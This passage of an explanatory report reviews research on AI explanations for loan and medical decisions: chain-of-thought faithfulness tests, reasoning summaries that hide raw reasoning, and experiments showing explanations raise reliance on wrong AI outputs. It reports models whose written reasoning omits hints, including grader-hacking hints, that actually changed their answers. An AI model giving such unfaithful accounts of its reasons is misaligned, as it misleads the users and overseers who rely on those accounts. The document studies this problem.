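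Newer reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, do better than these outdated models but still leave out a lot. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic's researchers added six types of hint to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Length is no sign of honesty, since chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

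Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chains mentioned them in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. The type of hint mattered too:

| Type of hint | What it tells the model | Chains that mention it |
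|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A data tag lists this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth type moved the hinted answer to the top of the list, but it changed too few answers to compare. The models were more likely to report hints that involved cheating than hints that involved ordinary social pressure. This is a bad sign for a lender, because the hidden influence there is more likely to be a manager's opinion than stolen answers.

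Young's higher rates do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in his test, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of a mention. The definition alone makes a large difference, since the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6% when he classified the same answers with keywords and a panel of three other models.

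The test may also stop working on the strongest models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that it needs models that fall for hints, which they say are increasingly uncommon. They quote Anthropic, which wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. The models Young tested still changed their answers in about 20% to 45% of hinted runs, so the test remains usable on many public models.

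### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Mayne and colleagues prefer a test that doesn't require the model to make a mistake. If the model's stated reasons are faithful, reading them should help someone predict its answers when the question changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed this test for language models. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, its stated reason was misleading, even though its answer about dolphins was right.

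The reader first predicts the new answer without seeing the reasons, and then again after seeing them. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if a reader predicts 80 of 100 answers correctly without the reasons and 86 with them, errors fall from 20 to 14, a gain of 6/20 = 30%. If the reasons make predictions worse, the gain is negative.

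Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most came from real records about patients, employees and bank customers, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other language models tried to predict the tested models' answers. Seeing a model's stated reasons improved these predictions for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, this was 4 to 11 more correct predictions per hundred.

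Mayne and colleagues tested how much of this gain depends on self-knowledge by replacing each model's reasons with those of a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by even less for the other families. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, since their own reasons were consistently better. But most of the gain comes from having any sensible account of why someone might give that answer, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

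Between 5% and 15% of the reasons were highly misleading: all five readers predicted the wrong answer after seeing them. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Moral dilemmas like this had the lowest average gain, 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. When the models predicted people's incomes, however, changes in education and occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation, while changes in sex, race and age did not. So most of these failures do not look like attempts to hide prejudice.

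All of these tasks had two possible answers and a short list of features, as a loan decision does. Results are worse for open-ended requests. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on such requests and found that two models' explanations did not help readers. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

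Language models also read explanations differently from applicants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran the test with people as well, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the test both to a model's own reasons and to feature attributions put into words, so a lender could use it to choose between types of explanation.

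### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought alone does not explain an answer. They require four things of a faithful chain:

- Each step matters to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.
- The answer depends on the written reasoning and not on something else.
- The chain discloses every critical cause, though not every calculation.
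- The reasoning is sound. They apply this less strictly, because a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning correctly.

A chain that leaves out a decisive hint fails on the first three. Chains can also fail when there is no hint. In one of Barez and colleagues' examples, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the long side is 16, but then uses the correct value, 13, and gets 30. Following the written steps would give 33, so the model must have made the correction outside the text.

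They think the cause lies partly in the design of language models, which carry out many computations in parallel, while a chain of thought can present only one line of reasoning at a time. Much of the evidence for this comes from small models. They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought, and found that 217 relied on the chain being a true account of the model's reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

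Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses an incomplete chain with an unfaithful one. Any readable account has to leave things out. They took chains that had failed the hint test, from three small models, and replaced each with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one 60% did, so those chains had affected the answer even though they omitted the hint.

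They also had the models write 128 chains for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains would mention it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual marks, writing more chains made little difference.

This shows that the rest of a chain of thought can still be useful when it omits a hint. That helps the refused applicant much less, because he receives only one letter, not 16. If the manager's opinion turned an approval into a refusal, a letter that mentions only the applicant's debts misleads him, whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete. Barez and colleagues' third condition seems right for him because it requires only the critical causes.

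Others accept that many chains of reasoning don't affect the model's answer, but think a chain is informative when the model needs it to reach that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model's performance depends on it, but that chains can also be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on its answer.

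Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written chain of reasoning by inserting an error into the chain, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, the model whose stated view of debt contradicted its attributions on the loan data. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, which were easy for the model, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of error did not explain the difference, since wrong numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task. The experiment shows only that the answer depends on the chain, and the model may still have used something it did not write down.

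How much a lender can learn from a chain therefore depends on whether the model needs written reasoning to assess a loan. A model may be able to judge 21 figures without writing anything, and *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) notes that chains often bring little improvement on softer problems such as commonsense reasoning. The lender can check by replacing the chain with dots and asking the model for its recommendations again. If hardly any change, the chain probably didn't produce them.

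A chain of thought can be useful even when it does not show how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model recognises a disease because the case resembles one in its training data, but justifies the diagnosis from textbook medicine. Barez and colleagues concede that this explanation can help a doctor verify the diagnosis, although it may also hide a systematic error. The doctor then has to judge it as a justification, as she would a colleague's argument.

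People rationalise too, so requiring a model's stated reasons to be its real ones may look like the double standard that Zerilli and co-authors object to. Barez and colleagues answer that a court or employer can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a model's chain of thought without checking it. Researchers may also examine a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

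OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning text of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was a weaker guide to the model's behaviour than that of earlier models, although some people hope that the gap between stated and real reasons will close as models improve.

### What users see instead of the reasoning

A faithful chain of thought helps users only if they can see it. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic tells customers that the text they see is "never the raw chain of thought". The full version comes back only in encrypted form, and software can leave out the summary too. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* says that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, omits the summary by default.

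In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic justified the summaries by saying that they keep the benefits of the reasoning while preventing misuse. A competitor could, for example, train its own model on the full text. That is a legitimate commercial concern, but it has nothing to do with whether the summary is accurate. Customers still pay for the full reasoning, including the part they cannot read.

A summary can also omit a reason that the chain of thought mentioned. In the invented example, 30 of the 120 chains mentioned the manager's opinion. If the summaries kept it in 24 of these, a loan officer would see it in 24 of the 120 cases, or 20%. She could not tell whether a missing reason was absent from the chain or only from the summary, and the lender could not compare the two to check.

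The applicant usually sees even less, because the final answer is a separate text from the reasoning. Young searched the reasoning texts and the answers for words connected with the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's public model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, and an answer need not repeat everything in the reasoning. But a letter copied from such an answer would leave out the decisive influence even where the model had mentioned it in its reasoning.

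A summary is therefore better seen as a report on the reasoning text than as an explanation of the decision. A lender that must describe the procedure it actually applied should not rely on a summary without further checks. Some checks do not require access to the full reasoning. If the summary gives high debts as the reason, the lender can test this counterfactually by lowering the debts in the application and running the model several times, because its answers vary. If the model still recommends refusal, debt was not decisive on its own, and the letter should not present it as the reason.

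## Measuring whether an explanation improves the user's decision

A faithful explanation can lead a loan officer to a worse decision, for example when a long list of true attributions distracts her from a mistake in the file. An unfaithful explanation can also help her if it happens to mention something worth checking. A lender therefore cannot use tests of faithfulness to determine whether explanations improve its officers' decisions. It has to give explanations to some officers and not to others, and compare their decisions.

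### Three groups and two scores

A lender could run the experiment as follows:

1. Take past loans whose outcome is known, and run the network on them. Include enough loans on which the network was wrong.
2. Divide the loan officers into three groups at random: no AI, output alone, and output with explanation.
3. Have every officer decide on the same loans.
4. Calculate each group's accuracy separately for the loans the network got right and the loans it got wrong.

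Researchers sometimes leave out the condition in which users see only the AI's output, and then they cannot tell what the explanation contributed. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe an experiment that included this condition. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. The prediction alone added 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant.

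Separate scores matter because an average can hide overreliance. Suppose loan officers are right 70% of the time on their own and the network is right 83% of the time. If the explanations convince every officer to copy the network, accuracy rises to 83%, which looks like a success. But the officers now accept all of the network's errors, so the lender is paying them to check its decisions without catching any mistakes.

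The overall effect of an explanation, compared with the output alone, is

net gain = p × a − (1 − p) × b

where p is the AI's accuracy, a is the number of percentage points the explanation adds when the AI is right, and b is the number it costs when the AI is wrong. Ideally b would be negative, because the explanation would help people notice errors.

It is difficult to measure b reliably. If the network is right on 95% of loans, a test with 100 loans contains only about five errors. The lender can include more errors and weight the two scores by the real proportions afterwards. But if it includes too many, officers may notice and trust the network less than they would at work. The lender also does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its test loans come only from applicants it once approved.

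### Why ratings cannot replace the experiment

Asking users whether an explanation was clear or increased their trust is much easier than measuring whether it improved their decisions. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging systems. For each outcome, the table counts only the studies that measured it explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
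|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against accepting wrong outputs | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations do well on almost every measure except protecting users from wrong outputs, which few researchers tested. In one of the negative studies, researchers deliberately chose cases the AI got wrong, and clinicians still followed it in 86% of them.

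Higher trust is an improvement only if people trust the right outputs. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system. Misleading explanations could have the same effect. Users also often misjudge what they have understood. Ud Din and colleagues mention a study of 27 ophthalmologists whose actual comprehension of AI outputs often differed from their own assessment of it.

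### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that score right and wrong outputs separately. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a different title. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the main figures from that version, and they match those in the preprint.

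In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether the mole was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless nevus. A deep network had classified the photographs, and the researchers chose them so that it was right on ten and wrong on two, an accuracy of 83.3%. Each participant got one of four kinds of assistance:

- the network's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation
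- the prediction and a GradCAM heat map
- the prediction and similar images with the same diagnosis
- the prediction and a written explanation from GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can process images

GPT-4V wrote a justification for whatever a separate network had predicted, so its text did not describe how that network reached its output.

Overall, participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% after they saw the AI's output. They would have been even more accurate if they had always copied its answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of assistance.

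| Assistance | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation increased both the benefit of right predictions and the damage from wrong ones. This would be expected if explanations made people follow the network more often without helping them tell when it was wrong. The overall differences between the four kinds of assistance were not statistically significant, but the loss was significantly larger with written explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035).

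Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the network was right, written explanations helped participants more than heat maps or similar images, and the advantage was clearest among explanations the dermatologists rated poor. Written explanations also weakened the link between participants' confidence and their accuracy when the network was wrong.

The text rarely described anything that was not in the picture. In one case, the network mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation stated that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person can confirm this by looking at the mole but does not know how often harmless moles are asymmetrical too, so checking the statement makes the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

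### Physicians on a harder task

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with the same four kinds of assistance. A different network, with an expected accuracy of 79.2%, supplied the predictions.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. AI assistance raised these rates by 21.5 and 43.5 points, respectively, which suggests that many physicians added the AI's diagnosis to their list but did not put it first.

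When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any kind of assistance. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia University's DBMI, calls expertise a "firewall". But physicians who were right 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose. A physician who could not identify the rash and then copied a wrong AI diagnosis would be wrong both times, so her score would not change. To measure overreliance, researchers would have to count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong answer.

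Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on cases where the AI was right. This supports the claim about expertise, but the measure has a similar weakness. A student who knows little about skin disease will probably be wrong on the cases where the AI is wrong, even if she ignores the AI.

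Among the physicians, the bare prediction improved accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe says that clinicians performed best with the bare prediction. That is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written explanations to a 4.4-point advantage. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that written explanations made physicians less accurate than the bare prediction did, and no evidence that they made them more accurate.

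Written explanations did have one benefit, a closer correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). A physician who knows when she is unsure can order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist, but a score based only on the diagnosis does not measure this benefit.

### When a written explanation pays

The results for lay people can be used to estimate how accurate an AI system must be before written explanations do more good than harm. The following is arithmetic on the preprint's averages, not a finding of the experiment. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it was wrong. The net gain is zero when

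p × 4.8 = (1 − p) × 6.5

so p = 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 57.5%. Above this accuracy, written explanations prevent more errors than they cause. A coin toss gets 50% on a task with two answers, so almost any system worth using would pass.

This treats all errors as equally bad. At the study's accuracy of 83.3%, the AI is right on 1,000 of 1,200 decisions and wrong on 200. Written explanations prevent 48 errors (4.8% of 1,000) and cause 13 (6.5% of 200). They do more harm than good if an error they cause is more than 48/13 ≈ 3.7 times as bad as one they prevent.

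That could easily happen with moles. Most of the participants' improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles, so the errors prevented may have been mostly false alarms, which lead to a doctor's visit or perhaps a biopsy. A missed melanoma can be fatal. Suppose half of the 13 errors caused are missed melanomas, and all the other errors, both caused and prevented, are false alarms. Written explanations then do more harm than good if a missed melanoma is more than about 6.4 times as bad as a false alarm, which it surely is.

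The calculation assumes that an explanation's effects stay the same when the AI's accuracy changes, but people who notice many errors would probably follow the AI less. It also does not account for sampling error, which is large. In Xu and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for participants' backgrounds, the 95% confidence interval for the extra loss runs from 0.3 to 9.3 points. With the gain fixed at 4.8 points, the break-even accuracy could be anywhere from about 6% to 66%.

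### Showing the AI's view first

In Xu and colleagues' study, some participants judged each photograph without the AI and then saw its output. Others saw the output from the start and later reconsidered their answer with the output hidden. Among both lay people and physicians, final accuracy was about the same in either order.

But seeing the AI's view first seemed to make people more deferential. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average, though this was not significant once the researchers controlled for other differences. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group with written explanations. According to the preprint's abstract, this order also led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong, but the results in the main text support this only weakly, especially since the measure of deference is imperfect.

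Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) cite conflicting research, in which diagnostic software improved accuracy when it made suggestions before physicians had formed a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. Both could be right, because an early suggestion has more influence, which helps when it is correct and harms when it is wrong. A lender that wants its officers to decide first also has to pay for a full human assessment of every application, including the easy ones.

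### Medical students and innovation screeners

Two other experiments found that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong advice. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital work through 15 real cases each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The students estimated the probability of each diagnosis, received advice from GPT-4 with or without an explanation, and then estimated the probabilities again. They earned more for accurate estimates. GPT-4 was right 73.4% of the time.

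Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues report a net gain of 3.2 points, but that figure includes only the gain from cases where the advice was right. Subtracting the loss from the other cases gives 0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9 points. The gains and losses would cancel out if the advice were right about 52% of the time, a slightly lower break-even accuracy than for Xu and colleagues' lay people.

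The probabilities also show how reliable the students took GPT-4 to be. Roughly, if a student considers two diagnoses equally likely and raises the probability of one to 88% after GPT-4 recommends it, she is treating the advice as 88% reliable. On average, students treated explained advice as 88.2% reliable when it was right and 79.2% reliable when it was wrong. They trusted wrong advice a little less than right advice, but trusted both more than GPT-4's actual accuracy justified.

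The effect depended on how sure the students had been beforehand. Among the least certain, explanations added 13.8 points when the advice was right and subtracted 14.4 when it was wrong, while confident students hardly changed. When the students predicted how much they would learn from the advice, they underestimated the influence of explained advice by 23%. A lender should therefore not rely on its officers' own reports of whether explanations sway them.

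*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) compared all three groups in a real competition. One group had no AI, one saw GPT-4's recommendation, and one saw its recommendation and reasons. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 entries should advance. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, the entries were proposals for improving access to health care, and 72 of the evaluators were experts.

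The Harvard summary of this experiment, based on a 2024 working paper, called recommendations with reasons particularly effective because evaluators were more likely to follow them, which treats compliance as improvement. In the 2025 conference paper, both AI groups made better decisions than the group without AI, but adding reasons did not improve decision quality. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on what appears to be a later version, in which bare recommendations improve decisions and explained ones do not, although people follow the explained ones more.

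Wright also reports that evaluators given explanations were especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, so they rejected more entries that an expert panel thought should advance. The panel's view is an opinion, unlike a biopsy result, and could be wrong about an unusual idea. But mistaken rejections are a particular concern in lending, because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

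### Radiologists who did better with reasons

Spitzer and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

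The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists rated the kinds of help as about equally useful, so asking them would not have revealed these differences in accuracy.

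The evidence that reasoning helps people catch errors is weaker than the overall result. Radiologists adopted 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% when they saw the bare diagnosis, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. Reasoning substantially reduced these errors only compared with the list, where radiologists adopted between 63.3% and 80.0% of the wrong diagnoses.

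GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 diagnoses right instead of 15. That extra case could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points, if radiologists follow correct advice about 90% of the time and would otherwise have got the case wrong. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all formats, reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where advice made the most difference, and reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that controlled for GPT-4's correctness. Reasoning did not noticeably increase overreliance, a better result than lay people had with written explanations of moles.

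Another experiment suggests that explanations can help experts. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with AI predictions alone and 82.7% accurate when they also had explanations (p = 0.013). Although average accuracy rose, individual results again varied. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse.

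In Ud Din and colleagues' review of 51 clinical studies, 23 of the 34 studies of diagnostic decisions were positive. These include the neurosurgeon experiment, even though its heat maps added almost nothing to the bare predictions. The review also rated 31 of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, and 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer.

Evidence from everyday care is even scarcer. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI used with portable scanners, phone cameras and similar devices in clinical settings. Only two gave users explanations, and none tested whether the explanations influenced decisions.

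### Why the results conflict

In most of the experiments, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's correct outputs. Explanations also made lay people, medical students and innovation screeners accept more wrong outputs, but they seem to have had little effect on how often the radiologists did.

Expertise probably explains part of this. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced users the explanation "may become part of the evidence". The results for uncertain medical students fit this account. However, job titles are a poor guide to expertise. The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment were experts compared with the public, but they could rarely identify the skin conditions without help.

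The effort needed to check an explanation may matter as much. An explanation helps people catch errors only if checking it is easier than solving the problem from scratch. A radiologist who reads that a lesion has a certain feature can look for it on the scan and knows what it means. An innovation screener who reads that a proposal has no realistic plan for growth has to go back through the proposal, and Wright quotes the researchers as saying that persuasive text replaced independent verification. A loan officer can check a stated debt against a bank statement within a minute, but she cannot check whether the network gave that debt the right weight. None of these experiments varied the effort of checking while holding everything else constant, so this remains a conjecture.

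Explanations also differ in whether they contain any sign of an error. GPT-4V wrote its explanations of the moles to support a prediction it had been given, so they could sound equally good whether the prediction was right or wrong. Khanna and colleagues, comparing GPT-4 with people, cite research in which people explained their correct answers more richly than their wrong ones, which helped listeners choose. They report no such difference in the AI's explanations. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study saw reasoning that led up to the diagnosis, where a mistake can be visible.

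Under time pressure, a busy officer may skip the explanation or accept it without checking. The radiologists had no time limit for reading the step-by-step explanations, which averaged 189 words compared with 63 for the bare diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues controlled for decision time and text length, the advantage over the bare diagnosis shrank to 2.5 points. Ud Din and colleagues describe the only real-time trial in their review, in which 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heat maps during their normal work. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Ignoring an explanation avoids overreliance on it, but also means that it can't prevent errors. Formats that make people check an output before accepting it might do better, since both positive results on wrong outputs in the review came from such formats.

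The AI's accuracy determines the weight of each effect. All five experiments with explanations from a language model used a version of GPT-4 to write them. In the four medical experiments, the AI diagnosed about 65% to 83% of cases correctly. Newer systems make fewer mistakes on many tasks, which makes explanations look better on average. If the effects on lay people stayed the same, written explanations at 98% accuracy would prevent about 36 errors for every one they caused. But the errors they caused would be among the few cases where a person needed to correct the AI.

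## Recognising explanations that excuse a decision or are misread

Some explanations make a decision easier to accept without giving any reason for it. A loan officer who is persuaded by the explanation of a wrong score has at least weighed a reason, but the readers of these explanations have none to weigh. Other explanations are accurate, but readers conclude more from them than they support. The provider may be honest in both cases, so a reviewer who looks only for false statements will miss these problems.

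### Reasons without content

A refused applicant might accept even a permissive explanation such as "Our model assessed 21 factors in your financial profile". The best-known evidence for this is an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, in which a researcher asked people who were about to use a copying machine to let the researcher go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. This rose to 94% when the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", and to 93% with "because I have to make copies", which adds no information to the request.

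The effect depended on the size of the favour. For a 20-page request, 24% agreed without a reason, 24% with the empty reason and 42% with the real one. Only about 15 people heard each version of the five-page request, so the rise from 60% to 93% amounts to five people. When the psychologist Valerie Folkes repeated part of the experiment in 1985, people agreed less often if the reason was within the asker's control, such as not wanting to wait. An empty reason may persuade people to grant a small favour, but these results are weak evidence that it would satisfy someone who has just been refused a loan.

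Malin Eiband and co-authors tested the same idea in 2019 with an AI prototype that recommended meals. Thirty people in a laboratory received no explanation, a real one or a placebic one, and those with placebic explanations reported about as much trust as those with real ones. Bove and colleagues cite this and another 2019 study as showing that having an explanation increases trust regardless of its quality. That conclusion rests partly on a sample too small to show that two kinds of explanation work equally well. Trusting a meal recommender is also very different from accepting a refusal.

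An explanation can be informative without showing whether the decision was right. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) used a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments to compare explanations of how an algorithm decides with explanations of what it is for. Participants regarded a statement of purpose as fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. A lender might truthfully write, "We use an automated system so that every applicant meets the same standard." If that standard marks people down for living on certain streets, the sentence describes the lender's intentions but doesn't explain why an applicant was refused.

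Pictures can reassure people in the same way. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes the researcher Upol Ehsan's test ride in an Uber self-driving car. A "pacifier" screen for nervous passengers showed the road as the car detected it, with hazards in orange and red and safe zones in blue. Ehsan took this to mean that he should not worry. The display may have been accurate, but a passenger cannot tell from the colours whether the car will brake in time.

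### Relevant features and hidden bias

Lists of sensible-looking features can make people less alert to discrimination. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with short biographies. An AI system predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor, and participants could override it. Some participants saw explanations highlighting job-relevant words, some saw explanations highlighting gender-related words, and others saw no explanation.

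Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from De-Arteaga's business school, Texas McCombs. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than those of people who saw job-related words. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* adds that neither type of explanation made people more accurate than no explanation did. Participants who saw job-related words often assumed that the system had no gender bias and were less likely to override it.

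An explanation that mentions no sensitive words does not prove that a decision was fair. A model can avoid the word "she" and still pick up a person's gender from other words that are more common in women's biographies. Similarly, a refusal letter that lists income, debts and postcode mentions neither sex nor ethnicity, but the postcode may stand in for ethnicity. Researchers use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the mistaken idea that a system cannot discriminate on a feature it does not use.

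According to Schoeffer and colleagues, explanations that looked relevant to the task led people to rely on the AI in ways that reinforced errors matching gender stereotypes, such as classing a female professor as a teacher. They conclude that feature-based explanations do not reliably make decisions fairer.

Explanations that highlight gendered words do not solve the problem either. Someone who overrides the AI whenever "she" is highlighted will reject correct predictions along with wrong ones, because the highlighting doesn't show whether a given prediction is mistaken. An auditor who wants to know whether the system treats women worse can learn more by comparing its error rates for women and men. That requires data on many decisions, but no explanations.

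### When the system takes the blame

An explanation can also make the decision-maker feel less responsible. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), had 200 people classify prices online with help from a fallible AI. The researchers varied whether participants also saw which features had led to each recommendation. They then counted how often participants gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the AI's correct one.

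Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which had opposing effects on the harmful switches. Perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer of them. But participants who found the system more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the decision, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. Comparable effects did not appear for correct advice, so the extra trust did not bring a matching increase in corrected mistakes.

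Statisticians call this pattern competitive mediation, and an average can hide the harmful effect. To take invented numbers, suppose explanations prevent six harmful switches per hundred decisions by helping people spot errors, but cause five by raising trust and shifting responsibility. An experiment that measured only the total would show one fewer harmful switch per hundred decisions, and explanations would seem to make little difference. A lender that could keep the first effect and suppress the second would do much better. The balance between the two effects will vary by task.

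The evidence for the indirect effects is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect of explanations. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but they could not randomly assign trust or a feeling of responsibility. People inclined to blame the machine may also copy it for other reasons. The task was repetitive, and participants had little at stake in any single answer. A loan officer who signs each refusal has more to lose. But if she handles 40 files a day, she has the same motive to save effort, and an explanation attached to the score lets her feel that the thinking has already been done.

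### Loan officers who preferred not to know

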